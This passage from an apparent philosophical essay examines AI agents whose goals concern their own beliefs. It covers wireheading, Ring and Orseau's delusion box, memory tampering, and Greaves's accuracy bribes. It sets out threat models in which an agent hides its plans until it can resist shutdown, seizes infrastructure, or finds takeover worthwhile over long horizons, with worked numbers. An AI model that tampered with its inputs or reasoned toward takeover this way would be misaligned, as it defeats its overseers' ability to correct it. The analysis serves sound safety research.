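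Nagel's argument is about what curiosity is for, and a curious animal might still be content with a false answer. She accepts that the brain detects knowledge only indirectly, through surprise, which usually means that the animal is learning something. She compares this to thirst. Certain neurons respond to the concentration of ions, but thirst exists to keep the whole body's fluids in balance, not to produce a particular concentration near those neurons. In both cases, the signal can occur without its purpose being met, as when an illusion surprises an animal into a false belief. An engineer who rewards a machine for surprise because surprise usually brings knowledge is relying on the same imperfect signal.

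Nagel thinks machines can have knowledge. Her example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. At first it might win by luck with a bad move, but over millions of games a ranking of moves survives only if it keeps leading to wins in similar positions. When AlphaZero ranks the best move highest for this reason, Nagel counts the ranking as a factive mental state, because its truth explains why the program has it. However, AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of games, so it acquired knowledge without having the goal of knowing anything.

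Even a goal of knowing is different from a world-goal. Chalmers makes this point in reply to Grace Helton, who argues that life in a simulation with no other minds would be bad because we would lack knowledge of other people. He thinks the main problem would be the absence of other minds, not our lack of knowledge. Someone whose friends have minds, but who believes this only by luck, is nearly as well off as someone who knows it.

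### Does the content bring the world into the goal?

The earlier argument that a goal of believing something about diamonds must involve diamonds has a plausible premise. Godfrey-Smith (1998) observes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that theories based on biological function imply that an organism's history affects what its present thoughts are about. A machine with no suitable link to diamonds, direct or indirect, can't believe that there is one in its tray, so achieving the goal does depend partly on the world.

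But a machine that learned to sort diamonds last year already meets this requirement. If it now switches on D with a wire, then on most of the accounts above it will believe there is a diamond in the tray even when the tray is empty. The diamonds it saw last year explain why the belief is about diamonds, but the belief is still false.

Photographs work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she, not Trudy, played the right part in producing it. Someone who wants a picture of Judy in Paris therefore needs Judy to have stood in front of a camera at some point, but they can paste her into a picture of the Eiffel Tower without her ever going there.

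A defender of the argument could turn to a theory on which content depends on the future. Nagel mentions one from Cameron Buckner, who suggests that a representation's content is what it would indicate at the end of its most likely course of revision. D can mean "diamond" today, even though glass triggers it, because further learning would probably lead the machine to exclude glass. If the machine made sure it never learned the difference, D might stop meaning "diamond". A machine that wanted to continue to have beliefs about diamonds would then have a reason to keep learning about them. But it could still fool itself about the tray this afternoon if it left its ability to learn intact.

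The argument is even weaker for a goal that an engineer has written into a program. Code that rewards confidence usually reads a number from memory without checking what gave the number its meaning. If retraining changed D's meaning from "diamond" to "ruby", a program that scored D would still award the same points.

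## If the world causes the beliefs, does the goal reach the world indirectly?

Whatever gives state D its content, diamonds also matter to the sorting machine in a more ordinary way. On most days it comes to believe that there is a diamond in the tray because there is one. So someone who accepts that the content of a belief-goal doesn't make it a world-goal might still say that the causes of the belief do:

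1. The outside world causes a system's beliefs.
2. To change an effect, one must change its cause.
3. So a system with a belief-goal has to change the world, and its goal is a world-goal at one remove.

The second premise of this argument is false, although much everyday behaviour fits the argument. People who want to stop worrying about a leaking roof usually get it mended. But a driver can make a fuel gauge read "full" either by filling the tank or by bending the needle. The fuel moves a float, the float changes a current and the current moves the needle, so the driver can intervene at any of these steps. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a similar point about minds. Animals can be motivated to act in the outside world to achieve internal states, but an AI with enough access to its own internal states can more easily change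 them directly.

But the argument is partly right. The cook in bed couldn't expect to become more confident that the oven was off just by looking at it, and a one-line proof shows that the same holds for any system that updates its beliefs honestly.

### Why looking doesn't help

Let $H$ be the claim that a room holds diamonds, and let $e$ stand for each result that an observation might have. The agent gives each result a probability, $P(e)$, and knows that its credence would then become $P(H \mid e)$. Its expected later credence is

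$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_{e} P(H, e) = P(H).$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up the probabilities of all the ways $H$ could be true, one for each result, which gives the agent's present credence in $H$.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* is named after this law and illustrates it with witch trials. Spee, a confessor to many accused witches, noticed that accusers treated everything as proof of guilt. If a woman fled, they took it as a sign that she was guilty, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from fleeing. But an accuser who expects to become more convinced whatever she does should already be more convinced.

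Suppose an agent is 30% confident that the room holds diamonds. It can take a photograph, which will show a sparkle 90% of the time if there are diamonds and 20% of the time if there aren't. The chance of a sparkle is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A sparkle would raise the agent's credence to about 66%, and no sparkle would lower it to about 5%. The average of these two credences, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 30%.

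The agent can't raise its average credence above 30% by choosing when to stop taking photographs. If it plans to stop once its credence reaches 60%, it will get there at most half the time, because a higher success rate would push the average above 30%. It can succeed half the time only if every failure leaves it certain that there are no diamonds.

The proof applies to goals whose score rises in proportion to credence in one particular claim. Looking honestly can still help an agent with other goals about its beliefs. For example, if the agent scored points only for being more than 60% confident in the claim, one photograph would raise its chance of scoring from zero to 41%.

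An agent that wants the highest possible credence that there are diamonds can also change the fact or break the link between the fact and its belief.

Changing the fact works because evidence tends to favour the truth. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray on Average* states the general result that the expected logarithm of an agent's credence in the true state of the world is never lower after new evidence than before it, if we calculate with the probabilities that hold in that state. In our example, a photograph on average raises the agent's credence that the room holds diamonds from 30% to about 60% if it does, and lowers it to about 17% if the room is empty. An agent that puts diamonds in the room can therefore expect honest photographs to support the belief it wants.

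Breaking the link means tampering with the camera, the memory or the updating of beliefs.

### Buying diamonds or buying the belief

Suppose that the room is empty and the agent knows it. An agent with the belief-goal gains 100 from believing that the room holds diamonds, while an agent with the world-goal gains 100 from the diamonds being there. Mining some and putting them in the room subtracts 10 from either agent's payoff. Faking the camera image subtracts 2 and erasing the memory of having done so subtracts 1, for a total of 3.

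| Plan | Value to the belief-goal agent | Value to the world-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Mine diamonds | 90 | 90 |
| Fake the image and forget | 97 | −3 |
| Fake the image and remember | −2 | −2 |

The belief-goal agent fakes the image, and the world-goal agent mines.

The bottom row shows why the agent has to erase its memory of faking the image. An agent that remembers still has a credence of zero, just as Nozick's customers would know the truth if they remembered entering the machine. Erasing the memory may not be enough. If the agent keeps accounts, an unexplained payment of 3 or a gap in its records might make it suspicious.

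These values assume that the belief-goal agent counts whatever it will later believe. Under the belief-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues studied, the agent would instead judge those later beliefs by its present model, and the fake would be worth −3 to both agents.

Now suppose faking and forgetting carries a penalty of 15. The belief-goal agent gets 85 from it and 90 from mining, so both agents mine. They dig up the same diamonds and put them in the same room, so an observer could not tell from their behavior which agent had which goal.

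The cost of faking isn't the only thing that matters. If the fake costs 3 again but convinces the agent only nine times in ten, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 3 = 87, and mining wins. In general, if faking costs $f$, works with probability $q$, and mining costs $m$, the belief-goal agent fakes when

$$100q - f > 100 - m.$$

The agents differ most when mining takes a lot of effort. If it takes 150 units of effort, the world-goal agent does nothing, because the diamonds aren't worth that much. The belief-goal agent can still get a reliable fake for 3 units.

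A defender of the indirect-goal argument could reply that false beliefs are hard to maintain. The agent may look into the room again tomorrow or try to sell a diamond, and either could expose the fake. If renewing the fake takes 3 units of effort a day, four days of self-deception take 12, which is more than mining would have taken. This probably explains a good deal of human honesty, since fixing a problem is often easier than ignoring it for years.

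But the reply also depends on how much effort it takes to maintain a false belief. An agent might unplug the camera after one fake image, or alter how it updates its beliefs so that no later evidence could change them. A program with access to its own memory might do this once, with very little effort.

Suppose both agents have mined diamonds to fill the room, and a thief then empties it without either agent noticing. Only the world-goal agent has lost what it wanted. The causal link gave the belief-goal agent a reason to fill the room, but didn't make the diamonds part of what satisfies its goal. That goal is about the world only in the instrumental sense, and only while mining is the easier way to get the belief.

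The effort an action takes can change as a system becomes more capable. Faking an image may be very hard for an agent that doesn't know how its camera works, but easy once it has learned more.

### Buying accuracy with a false belief

Faking the image would not help an agent that wanted accurate beliefs, because its belief in diamonds would be false. Many philosophers give accuracy a special place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes *veritism*, the view that only true belief (or accuracy, for beliefs that come in degrees) has final value when we evaluate beliefs. A goal of accuracy might seem to tie an agent's beliefs to the facts.

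The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised cases in which it doesn't. In one, Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse and may come out in a minute. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten tosses a coin to decide whether to come out. If she is certain that there isn't, they all come out. In general, if her credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten comes out with probability $1 - x/2$.

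*Accuracy and the Imps* treats this as a bribe and examines it using two measures of inaccuracy. One of them, the *Brier score*, squares the difference between each credence and the truth. If Emily believes that there is a child in front of her, that belief adds no penalty. But her best credence for each imp is then 0.5, which adds 0.25 per imp, or 2.5 in total. If she denies that the child is there, that belief adds a penalty of 1. She can then be certain, correctly, that all ten imps will come out, so her total penalty is 1.

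The *logarithmic score* punishes confident mistakes more severely. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the credence in whatever is true, so giving no credence to a visible child has an infinite penalty. But Emily can still reduce her expected penalty by lowering her credence in the child to 5%. Each imp then has a 97.5% chance of coming out. Using natural logarithms, and scoring each claim together with its denial, her expected total penalty is about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she is certain that the child is there.

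Some philosophers reply that we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, not by the effects of holding it. Emily's evidence shows a child, so she should believe there is one. This seems right as an account of reasonable belief. But an engineer who builds a program to treat changes in its own credences as actions, and to choose whichever produces the greatest total accuracy, still has a problem, because that program would take the bribe.

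The bribe gives Emily a reason to bring the imps outside, but she doesn't care whether they play. If her false belief made them all stay indoors, she could predict that just as well and would score the same. Her goal, like the cook's goal of being right about the oven, can be met equally well whatever the facts are.

Another of Greaves's cases makes this more uncomfortable. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. If his confidence is $x$, his expected Brier penalty is $x(1-x)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when he is 50% confident. It is zero if he is certain he will make it or certain he will fall, so a safe landing and a fatal fall are equally good for accuracy.

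Public forecasts can work similarly. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will probably collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, while a reassuring forecast might keep the bank open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that several predictions could each be correct if the predictor makes it. Even a system whose only goal is accuracy might then effectively choose which one comes true. Developers could try to avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody heard the forecast.

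A system with more direct power over events could behave like the traffic forecaster that could close roads. Suppose it has to predict whether a delivery will arrive on time, and the chance is 50%. Its best forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If it can cancel the order, it can forecast a 0% chance of arrival and reduce its penalty to zero. Finding a perfectly punctual supplier would have the same effect, but cancelling is probably less work.

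An agent scored on accuracy instead of confidence can't gain simply by believing in diamonds that aren't there. But it may gain by making the world fit its beliefs, whereas an agent scored on confidence alone could just change its beliefs. Whether the forecaster has this incentive depends on how it chooses what to do. If it answers each question separately and doesn't consider how its answers or actions will affect later scores, it has no reason to cancel the order.

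### Would a self-absorbed system leave the world alone?

An agent that can easily alter its own states may seem harmless, because it could make itself certain or give itself the maximum reward and then stay idle. The grid agent in Aslanides's demonstration did roughly this when it reached the self-modification tile. Tomasik expects simple learners that find a way to wirehead by accident to get stuck too and accomplish little. A light-seeking robot, for example, might press itself against a bulb forever.

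Several researchers think a much more capable agent would be dangerous. Their arguments are mostly about reward, but they also apply to other internal states that an agent wants to maintain. An agent may be able to put itself in the state it wants by changing one memory cell. Staying in that state for a long time is harder, because the computer containing the memory cell needs electricity and spare parts. People may also notice the change and reverse it.

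*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares such an agent to a bear. A trainer can reward a cub with fish for doing tricks, but an adult grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish. An AI that planned to seize its reward would also have a reason to hide its plan, since people would switch it off if they found out too early. It might therefore cooperate until it had enough power to protect itself, and then take control of whatever its computer depended on.

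The argument starts from the claim that an advanced agent would pursue the reward signal itself, which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne illustrate with the example of the box and the camera. They add that no observation can refute the theory that the goal was to have the reward sent.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* argues that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling person might damage the camera, and that the agent could always use more energy to make this less likely. The agent would want to build a fortress around the camera and would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. According to *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom calls the general pattern *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI pursues some goal by turning most resources into infrastructure, at our expense.

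Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also suggest that successful and stable wireheading could require control over all existing infrastructure, citing Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal. Stability matters a lot here, because an agent that wanted to feel certain for only one minute wouldn't need to control infrastructure such as power stations.

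Whether an agent does better by staying quiet or by trying to take over its surroundings can depend heavily on the length of time considered, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has already set its reward to the maximum and scores one point for each year the reward stays there. If it stays quiet, there is a 1% chance each year that something will end the arrangement. If it tries to take over, there is a 30% chance that people will destroy it immediately. If it succeeds, the yearly risk falls to 0.1%.

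| Years that the agent counts | Expected points from staying quiet | Expected points from a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| No limit | 99 | 699 |

With these numbers, an agent that counts only the next ten years should stay quiet. A takeover becomes the better plan if the agent counts about 85 years, and with no time limit it is about seven times as good as staying quiet. The internal state the agent wants and the dangers it faces are the same in each case.

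*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore lists short planning horizons among the ways to make an agent less dangerous. Discounting future rewards has a similar effect. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.003% as much as an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to work for security that far off.

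*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed around this idea. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it prints text on a screen and a human operator types replies and gives it rewards. Its goal is to maximize reward in the current episode only, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The agent can't affect anything outside until then, when it has already received all the reward that counts, so power over the outside world would be of no use to it, even if it knew how to get it.

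The sealed room has to work, though, and the agent has to understand how it works. An agent that wrongly believed its current reward depended on later events outside could still have a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove only that the agent probably becomes unambitious in the long run, given an assumption about how it learns. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run. A short episode alone doesn't remove every reason to manipulate the operator, who is in the room and controls the reward.

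Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that assumes the worst. It considers enough of the most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and picks the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of those models is highest. Suppose one model implies that its reward is whatever someone types on a keyboard, and another that its reward is how satisfied its operators are. Taking over the keyboard might be worth 100 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model, while honest work is worth 50 under both. An ordinary agent that is 60% confident in the keyboard model expects 60 from the takeover and 50 from the work, so it chooses the takeover. The pessimistic agent chooses the work, because its worst case is 50 and the takeover's is 0. Cohen and Hutter describe this reassurance as informal too, and think people should demand more rigour from it than from the warning.

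Unlike a reward-seizer, an agent that deceives itself can lose its reason to protect the deception. The reward-seizer can keep accurate beliefs about its situation, so it can recognise an approaching engineer as a threat. The belief-goal agent in the diamond example has forgotten that the image is fake. If an engineer comes to clean the camera, the agent expects to see real diamonds afterwards and has no reason to interfere.

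The agent could foresee this visit before it erased its memory. It might build an automatic lock, or give itself a second false belief, that anyone who comes near the camera is a thief. People would then meet resistance from a system that believed it was guarding diamonds. But these precautions would add to the cost of the fake. If the total rose above 10, the agent would do better to mine the diamonds.

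## Which goals about beliefs lead an agent to deceive itself?

The agent that faked its diamonds had the goal of holding one particular belief. An agent whose goal is to predict well, or to learn as much as it can, has no preferred belief, so it is less obvious whether deceiving itself would help. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau compared goals like these by giving four kinds of agent the same way to deceive themselves. They argue that three of the agents would use it and that the fourth, whose goal is to learn, would not.

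### Four agents and a box

All four agents are modelled on AIXI, the theoretical ideal behind the grid agent. They differ only in what they score and how they weight future scores.

Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a short program for the box. The action affects the "inner environment", the real world outside the box, which then produces an observation. The box runs the program on that observation and passes the result to the agent. The program can leave the observation unchanged, as it does at the start, or replace it completely. A cleaning robot, for example, could program the box to show a spotless floor.

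The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world is likely to find one, because it will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings. Designers can also create shortcuts by accident. If they reward a robot for moving forward without hitting anything, hoping it will explore, the robot will soon learn to drive in circles.

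| Agent | What it scores | How it weighs the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Counts a fixed number of steps equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once | Each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation that it predicts correctly | Counts a fixed number of steps equally |
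| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that it first gave to everything it has now observed | Counts a single step in the future |

The last score is based on the probability of everything the agent has observed so far. The agent starts with a probability for each possible environment, and every observation rules out the environments that would have produced something else. The probability of everything observed so far is the total starting probability of the environments that remain, so an agent that wants this number to be small wants to rule out as many environments as it can.

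Prediction and knowledge are belief-goals, while the first two agents score their observations.

### Why three of them use the box

Let $p$ be the reward-seeking agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. A working box can supply the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use it is worth at least $p$ per step. To be generous to honest work, suppose that it would earn the maximum reward if there were no box. It is then worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will use the box once

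$$p > p\bar r + (1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. The true thresholds may be lower, because the calculation favours honest work. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires.

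The goal-seeking agent can be much less confident. Suppose it needs ten actions to reach its goal honestly, but only three observations to make it look as if it had succeeded. Since each step of delay halves the value, honest success is worth at most $2^{-10}$ and fake success is worth at least $p \times 2^{-3}$. Faking success is better once $p$ exceeds 1/128, or about 0.8%, so the agent would try the box even if it were 99% sure that there wasn't one.

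The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because learning that there is a box is easier than learning how the rest of the world works. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of mistakes an agent makes before it settles on an environment is roughly the negative logarithm (to base 2) of that environment's starting probability. Suppose the agent gives a total starting probability of 1/8 to environments that contain a box, and 1/1,024 to the one it is actually in. It will make about three mistakes before it believes in the box, but about ten before it knows its world. After the first three, it can program the box to show the same thing forever and never make another mistake.

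To use the box, the reward-seeker has to change only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The prediction-seeker and the goal-seeker have to replace what they observe, and Ring and Orseau describe them as blinding themselves to the real world.

### Why the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves it alone

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent starts with 16 equally likely worlds, four of which contain a box. It programs the box to show a row of zeros, and sees zeros. If it would have seen something else in the twelve worlds without a box, it has now ruled them out. Its score is minus the total starting probability of the four remaining worlds, or −4/16. More zeros can't improve the score, because the agent would see them in all four. If it lets real observations through, however, it may rule out three more worlds and raise its score to −1/16.

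In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that, unlike a reward, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because an agent already knows whatever it would put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* points out that their arguments about the three agents that use the box look formal but are not complete proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows its true environment when it plans, though they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. They conclude only that the ideal agent won't use the box *consistently*. A learning agent might well try it once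 or twice, since finding out that the box works would teach it something.

### When the agent can lose its code

These agents face no danger while they use the box. Ring and Orseau next put each agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they introduce a *survival agent*, which scores 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the environment can change the reward-seeking agent in only one way, by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to show a reward of zero. An intact agent can use the box to get the maximum reward at every step, while a simpleton gets nothing. An agent must therefore survive to keep getting the maximum reward, so the best plan for the reward-seeker is also the best plan for the survival agent. The argument covers only ideal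 agents that already know their environment, but they think learning agents would probably come to behave the same way.

This supports part of the warning that an agent with control of its own reward would try to protect it. It doesn't show whether the agent would harm anyone, because that depends on what threatens its program. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

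Caring about survival doesn't keep an agent curious. Suppose an environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent presses a certain button, then restores the program. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never press the button again, so it won't find out if the button later becomes harmless or even useful.

The prediction-seeker has a worse problem, because to notice threats it has to observe the real world, where it will make wrong predictions that lower its score. If it keeps its observations perfectly predictable, it can't detect those threats.

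A knowledge-seeker also has to keep its program intact, because an agent reduced to a simpleton can't choose what to investigate. Ring and Orseau expect danger to make the knowledge-seeker more timid. But staying intact isn't enough to achieve its goal, since an agent can be safe and learn nothing.

### Information and noise

The argument that knowledge can't be faked assumes that every possible environment is deterministic. In such an environment, anything an agent can't predict is something it doesn't yet know. Orseau (2011) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that, under certain ways of weighing the future, a knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores its world as well as possible without a teacher to give it rewards.

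In a world with real randomness, however, an observation can be unpredictable yet teach the agent nothing. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might stare forever at the static on a detuned television, and that one could well consider this self-delusion.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions a related condition on the original argument. A knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if the programs it can give to the box cannot produce every observation at random with equal probability. If they can, the agent could use the box as a source of random noise, like a detuned television.

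Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by changing what it scores. Instead of looking for improbable observations, the new agent looks for observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. To compare the two scores, we need a measure of uncertainty. The *entropy* of a set of probabilities is

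$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an outcome that is already certain has none. The *information gain* from an observation is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the observation minus their entropy afterwards. To find the expected gain, we average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent is undecided between two theories, A and B, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can run a test that gives "yes" with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. At the start, its beliefs have 1 bit of entropy. A "yes" raises the probability of A to 0.9, and a "no" raises the probability of B to 0.9. Either way, the remaining entropy is

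$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469,$$

so the expected gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The agent can also watch a display that shows one of four colours at random. All four colours are equally likely under both theories, so the display has 2 bits of entropy. But seeing any colour leaves theories A and B at a probability of 0.5 each, so the gain is zero.

An agent that looks for improbable observations prefers the display. Before the test, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the test result has only 1 bit of entropy. Of this, 0.531 bits are information about which theory is true, and the other 0.469 bits are noise that would remain even if the agent already knew. An agent that scores information gain prefers the test, because it counts only information about the theories.

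By the same reasoning, an agent that values information gain has no use for a box that produces random observations, as long as it knows how it programmed the box, because the observations would be equally likely under A and B.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. They report that it behaved as expected in various toy experiments.

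In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran similar tests in a grid maze like the one in the wireheading demonstration, with a dispenser that gave out rewards at random. They compared how much of the maze was explored by the repaired agent and by two older agents that look for improbable observations. In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, its rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict, and the two older agents stayed to watch them. The repaired agent had nothing left to learn, so all actions were equally good and it wandered at random, exploring slightly more than the others.

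The difference was much larger when the agents also had to learn the layout. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the repaired agent found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. The experiments used small simulated worlds and simple models, and the agents could plan only about six steps ahead. But they show that the two scores differ in the behaviour they produce, as well as in what can be proved about them.

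### Where to measure the gain

A delusion box changes what an agent observes, but not the agent's memory or how it updates its beliefs. If our undecided agent can also write to the memory cells that store its probabilities, it could set the probability of A to 100%.

If the score is read from the stored beliefs, this gives the agent a full bit, because the entropy of those beliefs falls from 1 bit to zero. The test has an expected gain of only 0.531 bits, and even an endless series of tests has an expected total gain of at most 1 bit.

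The result is different if the agent calculates what it would learn by updating honestly under its present model. The agent could write "A: 100%" whether A or B was true, so writing it is no evidence for either. The honest probabilities remain 0.5 and 0.5, and the gain is zero. The agent also has a reason not to overwrite its memory. Conditionalization can never raise a probability of zero, so after setting B to zero the agent couldn't learn anything more from the test.

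Each way of scoring the agent therefore selects a different action:

| Action | Entropy of what the agent will observe | Gain read from stored beliefs | Gain by honest updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | **0.531 bits** |
| Watch the random display | **2 bits** | 0 | 0 |
| Write "A: 100%" into memory | 0 | **1 bit** | 0 |

An engineer could call all three scores rewards for learning, but only the last one makes the agent run the test. That score follows the same principle as the belief-based rewards Everitt and colleagues studied.

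Even small differences in the definition can matter once an agent can tamper with its memory. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent that pursues reward but also makes exploratory "expeditions". They measure information gain by how far its beliefs have moved. If $w$ is the agent's probability for an environment $\nu$ before an observation and $w'$ is its probability afterwards, the gain is

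$$\sum_{\nu} w'(\nu)\log_2\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}.$$

For an honest agent, the movement of its beliefs gives the same expected gain as the fall in entropy, though the two can differ on a particular result. Suppose the first test comes back "yes" and the agent repeats it. If the second test comes back "no", the agent is back at 50/50 and less certain than before. That result scores −0.531 bits by the fall in entropy and +0.737 bits by the movement of beliefs. Averaged over both results, both measures give the second test a gain of about 0.21 bits.

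The two measures no longer agree if an agent can rewrite the beliefs that determine its score. Suppose it changes its probabilities from 50/50 to 99/1 and then back. Its entropy is the same as at the start, so the first measure gives a total of zero. The second gives about 3.2 bits, and the agent can keep adding to that total by repeating the change, without learning anything.

Tampering can also come from outside. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring imagine an environment that rewrites an agent's record of its past. The agent can sometimes detect this, because the record may contain actions it would never have chosen. But Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could rewrite the record of a prediction-seeker or a reward-seeker any number of times without including such an action. These agents can settle into habits, and an environment that can predict those habits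 can write a believable past. A knowledge-seeker never becomes fully predictable, so an environment could change its record only a limited number of times before including an action the agent would never have chosen.

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out simple transformations that would turn a genuine record into another believable one. Their check would probably also do little to stop an agent from forging its own record, since the agent could work out exactly what it would have done.

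The repaired agent's behavior also depends on what its designers count as a theory. A well-shuffled pack of cards has about 226 bits of entropy. If the designers include the order of the cards among the questions the agent should settle, it can shuffle the pack, look through it and gain 226 bits, more than 400 times as much as it expects from the test, and then do the same again. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter avoid this problem because their agent's theories are about how the whole environment works, and any such theory can treat the result of a fair shuffle as noise.

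### The dark-room problem

Some theories of the mind make people sound like prediction-seekers. According to *predictive processing* theories, the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions about its experiences. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's broader *free-energy principle* applies to all living things. It holds that organisms persist by minimising a quantity that we can think of as the mismatch between their models and the world (Lundh, 2026, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*). They can do this by revising their models or changing the world to match them.

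An organism like this could find a dark, quiet room and stay there, so it wouldn't need a delusion box. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that people could "hack" the supposed aim of their minds by going somewhere very predictable where nothing happens. People don't usually want to do this, which suggests that they have other aims. Orseau describes a similar danger for an agent that wants only to predict all its possible futures. It might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, while a knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in jumping.

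The usual reply, which Friston gave with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, is that surprise depends on the organism's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how varied an organism's states are from how surprising they are given its expectations. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 1/2 to an ordinary day and 1/1,000 to a day in total darkness without food. In information theory, the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the ordinary day scores 1 bit and the day in the dark scores about 10. An animal with a different model might be comfortable in the dark. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a bat, and Lundh quotes Friston and colleagues on animals that have evolved to live in caves.

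But someone who stayed in the room would presumably learn to expect darkness and hunger, and these would stop being surprising. The reply therefore needs some predictions that experience doesn't change. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark hold that some predictions about the body's needs have high *precision* from birth, which means roughly that the brain gives them a lot of weight. Other predictions gain precision through habit, or when people adopt the expectations of their parents and peers. In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone call this an appeal to optimism. An organism predicts that it will have a full belly. When it gets hungry, the prediction is wrong, so it eats to make the prediction true.

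Another reply relies on curiosity. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an organism that minimises its errors over the long term will explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. Lundh quotes a similar point from Friston and colleagues, that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the lights.

This may explain why an organism leaves a room it doesn't understand, but it doesn't explain everything people do for excitement. Sun and Firestone point out that people dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and sometimes seek surprise just for the thrill. People don't seem to do all of these things to improve their predictions. The philosopher Klein agrees that predictive processing arguably lacks a satisfying account of motivation.

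The appeal to optimism is more successful, but it changes the goal. A prediction that persists despite contrary evidence, and makes an organism act until it comes true, works much like a desire and has what philosophers call a desire's direction of fit. Lundh thinks that the dark-room objection fails, but also warns that prescriptions can't be reduced to descriptions, and doubts that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely to happen. An organism with the desire for food built into its predictions will leave the dark room to eat, but that doesn't show that an organism that wanted only to predict well would leave.

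The optimistic organism might also accept a delusion box. If its brain predicts the signals that normally come from a full stomach, a device that produced those signals would remove the prediction error just as a meal would. The organism would eventually starve, so natural selection would favor organisms that are hard to trick this way. An engineer who gives a machine the same kind of goal would have to prevent such tricks another way.

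### From certainty to learning

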